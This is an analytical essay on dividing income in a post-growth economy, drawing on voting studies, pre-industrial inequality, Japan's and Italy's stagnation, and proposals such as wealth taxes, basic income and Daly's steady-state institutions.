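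Brueckner and Gruener explain the pattern with a model in which an extreme party takes income from a minority and gives it to everyone else. Its supporters gain now but might be the next victims, and growth increases the income they could lose later. They argue that the far left is different because voters already know whom it would take money from.

The model also predicts that growth matters more in equal countries, where more people have incomes close to the level at which supporting an extreme party becomes worthwhile. In the eight countries with the lowest inequality, one point less growth raised far-right support by nearly one point, while in the other eight there was mostly no clear effect. Eight countries per group is a small sample for so large a difference. If the difference is real, reducing inequality would not make a country's politics immune to slow growth.

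Even so, an earlier version of the study, *Economic growth and the rise of political extremism*, concluded that extremists were unlikely to win majorities in OECD countries unless growth fell extremely far.

### Why banking crises are different

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) compared the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of about 100 banking crises. Their figures for extreme parties start in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after it.

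They also followed the vote year by year from the start of each recession, controlling for growth and inflation. They found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% within five years of a financial crisis, so a party with 6% would rise to roughly 8%. The far left made no comparable gain. Crises after the Second World War also reduced governing parties' vote share by an average of 4.4 percentage points and added about one party to parliament.

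Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. To check whether financial crises had a larger effect only because they were deeper, Funke and colleagues looked at severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per person fell by an average of 5.8% a year. The political effects were much weaker in these slumps too, so lost income alone does not explain the swing to the far right.

This may be compatible with Brueckner and Gruener's result, although it seems to contradict it. By their main estimate, a recession that pushed growth four points below normal would raise far-right support by about half a point, which other changes between two elections could easily obscure.

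In *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary of their work, Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may see a banking crisis as an inexcusable failure but forgive a slump caused by a war or an oil shock. Bailouts are also unpopular, and disputes between lenders and borrowers may be especially bitter. These explanations all concern who is to blame and who pays, which a government can influence even when it can't restore growth.

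Most of the effects disappeared within ten years. That is reassuring about a single shock, but economies usually start growing again after a crisis, so we can't infer from this whether voters would calm down if growth never returned.

### Falling behind the neighbours

Long regional decline is closer to lasting stagnation. Rodríguez-Pose, Dijkstra and Poelman (2024), in *The Geography of EU Discontent and the Regional Development Trap*, studied up to 1,166 small regions of the European Union. They compared each region's five-year growth in output per person, productivity and employment with growth in the EU, in its country and in its own past. A region's risk of being in a "development trap" is the share of these nine comparisons on which it does worse.

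In the national elections of 2018–2022, regions with a higher risk between 2001 and 2018 voted more for parties strongly opposed to European integration. This result held with controls for wealth, employment, education, age, migration and several other factors, but without them the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

How long trap risk lasted seemed to matter a great deal. Its estimated effect was more than eight times as large when Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues used average risk over 2001–2018 as when they used 2018 alone. Part of that difference is probably statistical, because one year's figures are a noisy measure of a region's fortunes and noise makes an effect look smaller. They also left out country fixed effects, so some of the result may reflect differences in the parties available to voters in each country.

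Dijkstra, Poelman and Rodríguez-Pose had earlier studied more than 63,000 electoral districts in *The Geography of EU Discontent*. They attributed the anti-EU vote mainly to local economic and industrial decline, combined with lower employment and a less educated workforce.

Six of the nine comparisons in the trap index are with other places, and three are with the region's own past. If every region in Europe stopped growing at the same moment, none would be growing more slowly than the EU or its own country, so each could do worse only on the three comparisons with its past. Its score would be at most 0.33, below the 0.5 that counts as trapped, and would fall to zero once the earlier period used for comparison also had no growth. These studies are therefore evidence about being left behind while others advance, which need not happen when growth ends everywhere.

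### What would carry over to a world without growth?

Slow growth usually comes with unemployment, inequality and local decline, which makes their effects hard to separate. Brueckner and Gruener went furthest in trying. In their simplest comparison, far-right support was higher when unemployment was high and when workers received a smaller share of income. Once they controlled for far-right support six months earlier, only growth still had a clear effect. So growth seems to matter in its own right, but its effect is small enough that a government could plausibly reduce extremism more by preventing banking crises than by raising growth a little.

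It is also doubtful that slow growth helps the far right mainly by making people more zero-sum. In the World Values Survey, the most zero-sum people place themselves about half a point further left on a ten-point political scale than the least zero-sum. If zero-sum thinking were the main link, far-left parties should gain from slow growth too, but neither voting study finds that they do. Fear of foreigners or anger at the parties in power may matter more.

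A larger problem is that nearly all of this evidence comes from societies that expected to grow. Country fixed effects make this worse because they remove each country's usual growth rate. Brueckner and Gruener therefore can't show what happens when slow growth is normal, only what happens when a country's growth falls below its usual rate.

The test of childhood growth comes closest to answering that question. People raised in a stagnant economy had no earlier boom to miss, yet they are slightly more zero-sum in their thinking than compatriots who grew up with growth. This counts against the hope that people get used to flat incomes, though the effect is too small to be much reason for alarm. These people also lived in a growing world and could see others getting richer. Countries such as Italy and Japan, where growth has been very slow for decades, offer a more direct test of how people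 divide income when they no longer expect much more of it.

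## How have societies without growth divided income?

Before about 1800, output per person hardly rose from one generation to the next. In most societies with usable records, a small elite took most of the income beyond what people needed to survive. Japan since about 1990 and Italy since about 2000 are much closer to what a rich country without growth might look like, and neither has returned to such an unequal division of income.

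### How much could an elite take?

A ruling class cannot take everything, because the people who work for it would starve. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) uses this limit to calculate an "inequality possibility frontier", the highest Gini coefficient a society can have while everyone still survives.

One example has 100 people who each need an income of 10. If total income is 1,050 and 99 of them get exactly 10, the last one gets 60. The Gini coefficient is then only 0.047, because only 50 is left to take once everyone's needs are met. If total income rises to 2,000 and the 99 still get 10 each, the last person gets 1,010 and the coefficient rises to 0.495.

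When the elite is a tiny part of the population, the highest possible Gini coefficient is

1 − 1/α,

where α is average income divided by the income needed to survive. At twice the survival level the maximum is 0.5, and at five times it is 0.8. (The formula also gives the share of total income that is left once everyone has enough to survive.)

Milanovic and colleagues divide a society's actual Gini coefficient by this maximum and call the result the extraction ratio. They calculated it for 28 pre-industrial societies, mostly from tables that list social classes with their estimated sizes and incomes. The average ratio was 77%.

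| Society | Average income ÷ survival income | Gini coefficient | Highest possible | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, AD 14 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 57% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 113% |
| United States, 2000 | 78 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 40% |

The 28 societies had an average Gini coefficient of 0.46, only slightly higher than the 0.41 of the countries that occupy the same territory today. But modern countries are much richer, so their elites could in principle take far more than they do, and their average extraction ratio is 44%.

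The four societies with ratios of about 100% or more were Mughal India, Spanish-ruled Mexico, British-ruled Kenya and the Maghreb, all of which Milanovic and colleagues class as colonies. A ratio above 100% could mean that some people temporarily lived below the survival level, or that the estimates are wrong. The estimates are certainly rough. Milanovic and colleagues assume a person could survive on $300 a year in 1990 prices. If the true figure was $400, which Angus Maddison used, Rome's ratio would be about 107% instead of 75%. The individual ratios are therefore not very reliable, but a higher survival income would strengthen the finding that elites took most of the surplus.

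Milanovic and colleagues conclude that growth is indispensable for social stability, because the same Gini coefficient means a higher extraction ratio when a country gets poorer. That is a reasonable worry for a society near the survival level, but a rich one has little reason for concern. In 2000, Italy's average income was about 62 times the survival level, and its extraction ratio was 36.5%. If incomes had halved and the Gini coefficient had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen only to about 37%.

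The worry applies again if people in rich countries insist on much more than survival. Suppose they would rebel at anything less than half the average income. The highest possible Gini coefficient would then be 0.5, and Italy would be about as close to its limit as Rome was. But growth would not help either, since the minimum would rise with the average.

### How inequality rose without growth

Elites in preindustrial Europe tended to increase their share. *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* (Alfani 2021) finds that inequality of both income and wealth rose almost continuously nearly everywhere in Europe between 1300 and 1800. The exception was the century after the Black Death, the plague that killed about half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352.

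Wealth inequality can keep rising after an economy stops growing. Alfani (2024) points out in *Inequality in history* that inequality kept increasing in the states of Florence and Venice, even though Florence's economy stagnated from the early sixteenth century and Venice's from the middle of the seventeenth.

Taxes were one cause of inequality. European states had to pay for larger armies and more expensive weapons whether or not their economies were growing, and they taxed the poor at higher rates than the rich. Around 1550, the Venetian state took 5.4–6% of the income of the poorest tenth and 3.9–4.4% of the income of the richest twentieth. By 1750, it took about 10% from the poorest and 7% from the richest.

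In any one year, this difference raised the incomes of the rich relative to those of the poor by only 2–4%. Alfani argues that it mattered more over time, because rich families could build wealth by saving what they did not pay in tax. The tax system could be defended with an argument still familiar today, that the rich contributed a lot. The richest twentieth paid nearly half of all taxes in 1550, although this was less than their share of income. Most people accepted a society of unequal ranks in which nobody expected equal treatment, and Venetians outside a closed nobility had no vote on taxes.

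Inheritance was another cause. Families in much of Europe usually divided property among several heirs, which broke up large fortunes. After the Black Death, rich Italian families increasingly used entail, a legal arrangement that passes most of an estate intact from one generation to the next. Entail was rare in Tuscany before the plague but common by the late fifteenth century.

Some inequality would have developed even without any of this. Marten Scheffer, Bas van Bavel and colleagues show that large inequality can arise from chance alone unless something counteracts it, according to SCOOP's *Bas van Bavel and colleagues on Inequality in Nature and Society*. In a simple example with invented numbers, every family starts with the same wealth, and in each generation a random half of families gain 50% while the others lose 50%. Total wealth never changes. After ten generations, the luckiest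 17% of families own 78% of it, and the typical family has less than a quarter of what it started with.

Real fortunes are less random than that, but the example shows why a society with fixed output can't set up a fair distribution once and leave it alone.

### Did only catastrophes reduce inequality?

The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only violent shocks have ever reduced inequality substantially. He counts four kinds: wars that mobilise a whole society, revolutions that transform it, the collapse of states, and deadly pandemics. In an extract in History News Network's *What Tames Inequality?*, he notes that smaller upheavals usually fail to reduce inequality, since most peasant revolts achieved little and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes more unequal.

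Each kind of shock reduces inequality differently. The Black Death killed workers but left land and buildings intact, so the survivors could demand higher wages. They could also buy land cheaply, because many heirs had more than they could farm. Italy's Gini coefficient for wealth fell from just over 0.7 around 1300 to about 0.62 in the decades after the plague. Scheidel explained in an interview with Stanford that when a state collapses, everyone gets poorer, but the rich lose most because their wealth depended on the state. Communist revolutions confiscated property outright.

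The two world wars brought destruction, inflation and very high taxes. The First World War wiped out 59% of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties, compared with 38% for the whole population. By 1945, the top rate of income tax had reached 94% in the United States and 97.5% in Britain.

Alfani's main criticism is that catastrophes of similar size have had very different effects. The plague of 1630 killed about 35% of the people of northern Italy, yet inequality there kept rising without interruption. By then, entail kept rich families' estates together. Wages did not rise, because merchants who were already losing business to northern Europe moved their money from manufacturing into land, so demand for workers fell along with the supply.

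Wars did not reliably reduce inequality either. Alfani finds only one European war between the Middle Ages and 1914 that clearly did, the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Germany's Gini coefficient for wealth fell from about 0.68 in 1600 to 0.59 in 1700, when Italy's was about 0.80. Other wars mostly increased inequality, because governments paid for them with taxes that fell hardest on the poor. More recently, the richest tenth of Americans increased their share of income from 42.8% in 2000 to 45.6% in 2021, despite a financial crisis and a pandemic.

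This evidence shows that a catastrophe isn't enough to reduce inequality, but it doesn't refute Scheidel's claim that large reductions haven't happened without one. Sweden is a more direct challenge, since it fought in neither world war and still became one of the most equal countries. Scheidel replies that the wars put pressure on Sweden too. That may be right, but if a nearby war counts as a catastrophe, the claim becomes hard to test, because few places in twentieth-century Europe were far from one.

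Even if Scheidel is right about the past, a peaceful society might still be able to reduce inequality. Much of the fall in inequality after 1914 came through progressive taxes and welfare states, and it continued for three decades after the fighting stopped. Once voters want those policies, a government can adopt them without a war. Poverty can also become less common after a catastrophe without the poor becoming better off. Alfani (2022), in *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times*, observes that an epidemic could reduce poverty either by killing poor people or by redistributing income to them.

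Pre-industrial history is a limited guide to a rich country without growth. Poverty limited how much pre-industrial elites could take, and a rich country would not have that limit. But most people then had no vote, public schools or state pension, and governments knew little about what anyone earned. Modern democracies have more income and better tools for sharing it.

### Japan: slow growth with nearly full employment

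Japanese share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and total output has grown slowly since. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, argue that this slow growth looks much worse than it was, because the number of people aged 15–64 also fell, by about 14% between 1991 and 2019.

| Average yearly growth, 1991–2019 | Japan | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
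| Total output | 0.83% | 0.70% | 2.58% |
| Output per person | 0.76% | 0.52% | 1.63% |
| Output per working-age adult | 1.39% | 0.79% | 1.65% |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26% | 0.71% | 1.53% |

Japan's output per working-age adult grew not much more slowly than that of the United States. From 1998 to 2019 it grew slightly faster, by a total of 31.9% compared with 29.5%. Japan has therefore grown slowly rather than stagnated, and its output per person was about 24% higher in 2019 than in 1991.

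Output per working-age adult is a good measure of how well an economy uses its workers, but it overstates how much better off they could become when they have to support a growing number of older people. The working-age share of the population shrank by 0.62% a year, which offset nearly half of the 1.39% annual gain in output per working-age adult. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also stress that total output still matters for public debt and pensions.

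Japan spread its work across more people. Over the 28 years, the number of people with jobs rose by about 23% relative to the working-age population, largely because more women worked, while average hours per worker fell by about 16%. Unemployment was about 2% in 1991, peaked at around 5.5% in the 2000s and was back below 2.5% in 2019.

Firms protected their existing staff but hired new people on part-time or temporary contracts, which grew from about a fifth of all jobs for employees to nearly two-fifths. People who left school or university in the 1990s and early 2000s fared especially badly, and many never caught up. Average real pay per worker barely rose.

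Income inequality rose somewhat in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because the population was ageing, and has changed little since. The Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits was about 0.33 in the late 2010s, which is ordinary for a rich country. Milanovic and colleagues list a much lower 0.26 for 2002, but they calculated it from published averages for groups of households, which hide the differences within each group.

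The government borrowed heavily to support all this. Its debt rose from about two-thirds of annual output in 1991 to well over twice annual output in 2019, but interest rates were so low that it could still afford the debt. Politics stayed calm by international standards. Prime ministers changed often, but the conservative Liberal Democratic Party was out of government for only about four of those 28 years. Sanseito, a party that campaigns against immigration under the slogan "Japanese First", made its first large gains in 2025, after inflation had cut real wages.

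### Italy: flat wages and angry voters

Italy comes closer to real stagnation. *Real GDP per capita* shows that its output per person rose by an average of only $92 a year after 2000, 15% of the yearly gain between 1961 and 2000. That is growth of about 0.3% a year. Between 2008 and 2019, Italy's output per working-age adult fell by 0.1% a year, while Japan's rose by 1.5%, according to the Cato Institute. After a strong rebound from the pandemic, Italy's total output grew by just 0.5% in 2025, 9colonne reports.

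Wages did no better. Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, said in a speech reported by Il Sole 24 Ore that real wages rose by only 6% before the pandemic and that inflation then pushed them back below their 2000 level. In early 2026 they were still 6.1% lower than five years earlier, the largest gap among the big economies that OECD (2026) compares.

Italy's unemployment rate followed a very different path from Japan's, rising above 12% in 2014, when more than two in five young people looking for work could not find any. By May 2026 it had fallen to a record low of 5%. But this figure leaves out the more than 12 million people in Italy who are not looking for work, two-thirds of whom are women. According to the OECD, only 62.8% of working-age Italians have a job, 9.3 percentage points below the average of its member countries. The unemployment rate in the worst-performing fifth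 of regions is over four times that in the best.

Italy's income inequality in the late 2010s was almost the same as Japan's, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.33. Napoletano and Toni (2025) report in *The Tartar Steppe of Italian Growth* that inequality of income and wealth has risen recently. Even so, a quarter of a century with almost no growth did not raise inequality nearly as much as Piketty's theory might suggest. The divisions between regions and between generations were more visible.

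More than 630,000 Italians aged 18–34 emigrated between 2011 and 2024. Net of arrivals, the country lost 441,000, or about 7% of its young people. Over 42% of recent leavers had a degree. Pogliotti, in *Italy is not a country for young people*, reports an official estimate that raising and educating the emigrants had cost €159.5 billion, or 7.5% of GDP. Spread over the 14 years, that is about half a percent of GDP a year, which is serious but not ruinous. Some of the loss is also temporary. Over the past twenty years, 1.6 million Italians of all ages moved abroad and 826,000 came back, according to Welforum.it's *Rapporto Italiani nel Mondo 2025* (2025).

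At every general election from 2001 to 2018, Italians who stayed in the country turned against the coalition that had won the previous one. The Five Star Movement, founded in 2009 to oppose the established parties, won a quarter of the vote in 2013 and a third in 2018, then fell to 15% in 2022. Brothers of Italy, a party with roots in the post-fascist right, rose from 2% of the vote in 2013 to 26% in 2022 and now leads the government.

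Stagnation cannot explain all of this, because bribery trials had destroyed Italy's old governing parties in the early 1990s, before the economy stopped growing, so voters already had weak party loyalties. Still, Italians show little sign of getting used to flat incomes after 25 years, although they can also see how much more people earn in Germany or Switzerland.

### Why did the two countries differ?

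Total output grew at almost the same rate in Japan and Italy, so total growth can't explain why Italy had so much more unemployment and political upheaval. Part of the reason is that Japan's output was nearly flat because it had fewer workers, which meant fewer people had to share the available work. Italy's output was nearly flat because its workers hardly became more productive. Its working-age population fell by only about 2%, with immigration making up for much of the shortage of births, as *How an Economy Shrinks in Space* (2026) notes.

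The cause of Italy's productivity stall is less clear. Italy had no financial collapse like Ireland's, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suspect that its problems have deeper causes than the 2008 crisis. Napoletano and Toni point to an economy of small firms in traditional industries.

Productivity probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Japanese workers' pay barely rose either. Jobs and public borrowing probably did more to keep Japan calm. Japan has its own central bank and owes most of its debt to its own citizens and institutions. Italy gave up its currency for the euro, and in late 2011 lenders demanded more than 7% a year on its ten-year bonds, although its debt was much smaller than Japan's relative to output. Italy's government had to raise taxes and the retirement age during a slump, while Japan could keep spending.

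Immigration may also have mattered. Italy received far more immigrants than Japan, and its right-wing parties made immigration a central issue. Immigration helped Italy maintain its workforce, but it also gave people who already felt they were losing out someone to blame. Sanseito's success suggests that, as Japan's foreign population grows, Japan could react the same way.

With only two countries, nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed. Both countries also benefited from growth elsewhere, which would be missing in a world that no longer grows. They sold goods to expanding markets and used technology that other countries had paid to develop, and Japanese investors earned large incomes from faster-growing economies. Young Italians could move to Germany for higher wages, but moving would help them much less if German wages had stopped rising too.

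Neither Japan nor Italy planned for stagnation. In 2013 the Japanese government was still aiming for real growth of 2% a year over the next decade, but actual growth was less than half that. Italy's problems came partly from pensions and public debts that earlier governments had agreed to when they expected a larger economy.

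## Which institutions could divide income without growth?

Unlike the governments of Japan and Italy, Herman Daly planned for a flat economy. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), he proposed three institutions: resource quotas sold at auction, tradable licences for births, and a minimum and a maximum income.

### Daly's three institutions

Under a quota system, the government decides how much of a resource people may use each year and auctions permits for that amount. Suppose a country of 50 million people limits carbon dioxide emissions to 100 million tonnes, and permits sell for $100 a tonne. Firms pay the government $10 billion and raise their prices to cover it. If the government shares the money equally, everyone gets $200. A person whose purchases cause one tonne of emissions pays $100 in higher prices and gains $100 overall, while a person whose purchases cause five tonnes pays $500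 and loses $300 overall. Both still save $100 for every tonne they avoid.

In *Ten Point Policy Summary for Steady-State Economy*, Daly wants the permit auction to capture "scarcity rents", the extra income that comes from controlling something in limited supply. If the government gives the permits away, prices rise just as much, but the firms keep the $10 billion. Stratford writes in *The Threat of Rent Extraction in a Resource-constrained Future* that in the early years of the European Union's emissions trading, companies received free permits based on their past emissions and passed the cost of carbon on to customers.

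Stratford hopes that paying the money out to citizens would win support for tighter limits. Canada's experience is discouraging. The government returned about 90% of the money from its carbon charge on fuel to households, and most got back more than they paid directly, but it still scrapped the charge in 2025.

Daly took the idea of birth licences from the economist Kenneth Boulding. Each woman would receive licences for slightly more than two children, and people who wanted large families could buy licences from people who wanted small ones. This would hold the population constant and leave families some choice, but rich people could afford more children than poor people. The government would also have to enforce the limit. Fines for unlicensed births would make the child's family poorer, and preventing such births would require force. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced women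 to have abortions and sterilisations.

Most countries no longer have the problem that Daly's licences were meant to solve, since their fertility is already too low to keep the population constant. Daly later asked only that births plus immigration equal deaths plus emigration, and recommended voluntary contraception.

Daly proposed a guaranteed minimum income and a 100% tax on income above a maximum. He suggested that the highest income could at first be 100 times the lowest. CASSE, an American organisation that campaigns for a steady-state economy, also includes a minimum and a maximum income in its *Top 10 Policies for a Steady State Economy*.

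A 100% tax would raise little money, because few people would work for income they couldn't keep and few firms would offer it. The minimum would therefore need another source of funds. But if an executive's pay comes from hard bargaining rather than from raising the firm's output, the cap would still leave more for the firm's other staff and its owners. In 2014 the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva found that the rich countries that had cut their top tax rates most since the 1960s had the largest increases in the income share of the richest 1%, but did not clearly grow faster. This suggests that bargaining explains part of top pay, although a comparison of 18 countries can't prove it.

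Daly thought income limits would make minimum wages, rent controls and trade unions unnecessary. Stratford disagrees, because a limit on personal income leaves companies as powerful as before. If markets kept offering many people more than the maximum, and the public thought those people deserved it, the limit would probably not survive the next few elections.

### Taxes on inheritance, wealth and land

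Mill wanted to limit how much any one person could inherit. Owners could still leave their entire fortune to others, but they would have to divide it. With a limit of $2 million per heir, someone with $100 million would need at least 50 heirs. This reduces the incentive to build a fortune, but by less than confiscation would. It also counteracts the tendency of fortunes to concentrate by chance.

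Taxing inheritances could raise a lot of revenue in an economy that doesn't grow. If capital is worth six years' national income and passes to new owners every 30 years, people inherit about 20% of national income each year. A 30% tax would raise 6% of national income if nobody avoided it. In practice, OECD countries get only about 0.5% of their tax revenue from inheritances and gifts, because exemptions are generous and people can give wealth away early or put it in trusts. Ireland comes closest to Mill's idea of limiting how much each person may inherit. It taxes heirs on what they receive over their lifetime, but sets no maximum.

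A yearly wealth tax has to be higher in a flat economy to stop fortunes from growing relative to national income. If a fortune earns 4% a year and its owner spends none of the return, a 2% tax is enough when national income grows by 2% a year. When national income is flat, a fortune taxed at 2% still doubles relative to it in 35 years, and stopping that growth entirely would require a 4% tax, which takes the whole return. A lower rate is enough if owners spend some of their return or if the return falls when growth stops.

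The main risk of a wealth tax is that people will save less and let capital wear out, which would lower wages. This matters less in an economy that needs no net investment, but people still have to replace old machines. Many governments have also found wealth taxes hard to keep. Twelve OECD countries taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017.

Land is easier to tax because nobody can produce less of it or move it abroad. But the tax lowers its price. If a plot earns 4 a year in rent and buyers want a 4% return, it is worth 100. A tax that takes half the rent cuts its value to 50, and the whole loss falls on the present owner, who may have bought the plot last year with a mortgage. Stratford considers it a particular challenge to tax land rents without causing a crash in house prices. Mill would have spared existing owners by taxing only future increases in land values,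 but an economy without growth might have few increases to tax.

### Cash or free services?

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. If a flat tax takes a share t of all income and the government pays the money out equally, the Gini coefficient falls to

(1 − t) × its previous level,

as long as people's incomes before tax don't change. A 25% tax would reduce a coefficient of 0.40 to 0.30. People on the average income would pay as much as they received. Those on half the average would end up with 62.5% of it, and those on twice the average with 175%. This tax would come on top of the taxes that pay for existing public services.

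Evidence on whether people would stop working if they received a basic income is mildly encouraging. Alaska has paid all its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. In a Finnish experiment in 2017–18, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month and worked slightly more than a comparison group. But both payments were small and neither group paid a new tax to fund them, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a large basic income funded by taxes on wages.

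Stratford warns that landlords could take part of the money by raising rents, and employers by lowering wages, and cites research showing that housing benefit let British landlords charge more. The risk is greatest where supply can't expand, as with housing in a crowded city.

Free health care, schools, transport or social housing would avoid some of this. They also reduce inequality, because a service worth $5,000 adds 50% to an income of $10,000 but only 5% to an income of $100,000. The OECD estimated in 2011 that public services reduced income inequality in its member countries by about a fifth. But people can't exchange a service for something they need more, and the government has to limit use by queues or rules when the price is zero.

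*Identifying barriers towards a post-growth economy* (Strunz and Schindler, 2017) describes another problem, Baumol's cost disease. If factories become more productive and raise pay, hospitals and schools have to raise pay too, although a nurse can't care for many more patients than before. Services then become more expensive relative to goods, and disputes over the welfare state get worse. This would happen in a flat economy where people used rising productivity to work less, but not in one where productivity had stopped rising everywhere.

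### Who owns the capital?

Taxes redistribute the income from capital after its owners have received it. A government could instead own some of the capital and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska and Norway do something like this with public investment funds built from oil revenue. A country without such revenue has to buy shares or take them. If capital is worth three years' national income, buying a fifth of it costs 60% of a year's national income, or 3% a year for 20 years.

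In 1976 Rudolf Meidner, an economist working for Sweden's trade unions, proposed that large companies issue new shares each year worth a fifth of their profits and give them to funds run by the unions. Existing shareholders would have owned a shrinking part of each company. After years of opposition from business, the government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, and a later government abolished it in the early 1990s. Owners stopped a gradual transfer of ownership even in one of the world's most equal countries, with strong unions and a growing economy.

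### Two simulated packages

Jackson and Victor (2021), in *Confronting inequality in the “new normal”*, tested several of these measures together. They first published the results in 2018 as *Confronting inequality in a post-growth world*. They used their earlier model of a century of slowing growth, in which a small group of "capitalists" owns most of the wealth. They phased in three policies during the first 20 years:

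- a 50% tax on income above the average worker's, compared with 25% on income below it,
- a yearly tax of 2.5% on household wealth, and
- a basic income worth 10% of the average worker's wage, paid from shares that the state gradually buys.

They ran the policies in two imagined economies.

| | "Hyper-capitalism" | "Proto-socialism" |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | 5 | 0.5 |
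| Net saving | stays constant as a share of income | falls to zero along with growth |
| Income gap without the policies | widens greatly | narrows |
| Income gap with all three policies | narrows for 20 years, then widens again | under 10% after a century |

The basic income did least to narrow the gap, partly because capitalists received it too. Yet by the end of the century the state owned 20–30% of the country's productive capital. The stake is this large because, if wages are two-thirds of national income, a tenth of wages is about 7% of national income, or a fifth of what capital earns. Jackson and Victor note that doubling the basic income would require roughly twice as much public ownership.

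They conclude that taxes and transfers can't control inequality when institutions strongly favour capital. But they kept tax rates constant after the first 20 years, while a real government could raise them as the gap widened. As in their earlier simulations, they also used an elasticity of 5, which is extreme, though it might describe an economy in which AI replaced many workers.

In Jackson and Victor's model, if saving falls to zero along with growth, the income gap narrows even at an elasticity of 5 and without any new policy. They argue that stronger protection for workers would lower returns and so discourage saving, but they assume the fall in saving rather than model its cause. They also fix the growth rate in advance and leave out foreign countries, so no tax in the model can reduce output or drive anyone abroad.

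*Feasible Alternatives to Green Growth* (D'Alessandro, Cieplinski and colleagues, 2020) uses a more detailed model of France, with ten industries and 13 groups of households. It compares three packages that begin in 2019, running each 500 times because new technologies arrive at random in the model.

The green-growth package supports renewable energy, energy efficiency and labour-saving technology, and extends France's carbon tax to imports. The social-equity package drops the support for labour-saving technology. It cuts the working week from 35 to 30 hours and adds a job guarantee, under which the government hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage. The degrowth package adds a wealth tax and lower consumption and exports.

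| France in 2050 | No new policies | Green growth | Social equity | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for income (0.327 in 2014) | 0.343 | 0.352 | about 0.28 | 0.239 |
| Unemployment (about 10% in 2014) | 11.4% | 13% | 2% | 7% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions as a share of 1990 levels | 45% | 23% | 23% | 18% |
| Yearly growth of total output | about 1% | about 1% | about 1% | −0.7% |
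| Government deficit as a share of output (3.9% in 2014) | 0.7% | 1.5% | above 3% | above 3% and rising fast |

Inequality is lower under degrowth than under social equity, even though unemployment is higher. Under social equity, unemployment is 2%, so firms compete for highly skilled workers, whose pay rises faster than everyone else's.

In *Green growth alone causes greater inequality, a new model suggests*, Cieplinski presents the other packages as socially just alternatives. But the economy also grows by about 1% a year under the social-equity package, so these results support adding social policies to green growth more than ending growth. Part of the rise in inequality under green growth comes from the model's assumption that wages rise by only part of any gain in productivity.

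The degrowth results depend on a larger assumption. D'Alessandro and colleagues simply reduce consumption and exports, which they acknowledge "is certainly not a policy", and don't model what would persuade people to buy less. They also leave out France's financial links with the rest of the EU and the EU's limits on what governments may do. The degrowth economy still hasn't reached a stable state by 2050. Its output is shrinking and its deficit is growing, so its public debt would keep rising relative to output. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the study.

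### Who would have to agree?

A wealth tax that economists can simply assume in a model would have to win a vote in a democracy. Strunz and Schindler argue that conflict over income is the main barrier to a post-growth economy, and that supporters often misjudge who would resist it. The losers would include many people who aren't rich. Low-paid workers may need money more than a shorter working week. Pensioners vote in large numbers and would oppose smaller pensions, while business groups would oppose higher contributions from employers.

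Some would resist even if they lost no money. In 2006 China tried to publish a "green GDP" that subtracted environmental damage from output. Local officials whose regions would have looked worse lobbied against it, the environment agency and the statistics bureau quarrelled over it, and the government dropped the project.

Strunz and Schindler think that governments will have to compensate some of the losers, even unattractive ones. Their example is Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. The government paid the slave owners, and the enslaved people received nothing. In the United States, by contrast, the conflict over slavery led to civil war. Britain's payment was about 5% of its national income, and the government borrowed most of it. Growth later made the debt small relative to national income. Without growth, a debt of 5% of national income at 3% interest would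 cost 0.15% of national income every year until taxpayers repaid it, which is still affordable.

Compensation of this kind suits a single loss to a small group, such as the owners of coal mines. It can't make a broad redistribution painless, because paying the rich for everything they lose would leave them as rich as before. Strunz and Schindler also point out that some benefits of a post-growth economy, such as free time, produce no money to compensate the losers. They suggest turning only future productivity gains into shorter hours, so that nobody's pay has to fall.

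Stratford worries that if a cap on resources makes it harder to earn more by producing more, powerful investors may turn to rent seeking, for example by buying land, extending patents, blocking competitors and privatising public services. Rents and prices would then rise, the public would blame the cap, and politicians would abandon it. Stratford therefore wants governments to restrict rent seeking while they cap resources, and to campaign against specific unearned incomes instead of inequality in general.

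This is sound advice for land and permits, where unearned income is easy to identify. It is harder to apply to Stratford's full definition of rent, which covers any reward that exceeds fair pay for someone's work and depends on an asset others can't quickly copy. Such assets include brands and know-how. People would also have to decide collectively how much pay is fair, which they disagree about.

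### Leaving, hiding wealth and capturing the rules

Swiss cantons set their own wealth taxes, so researchers can see how owners respond to them. Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that cutting the tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. People moving between cantons accounted for about a quarter of the effect, and higher house prices for about a fifth. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so much of it was probably wealth that owners hadn't reported before. The response could be smaller in a country with better reporting, because Swiss banks don't report their Swiss clients' holdings to the tax office and moving to another canton is far easier than emigrating.

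One country acting alone can still tax what can't leave, such as land, buildings and the use of its natural resources. It can also tax people who move abroad. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it taxes many rich people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they own.

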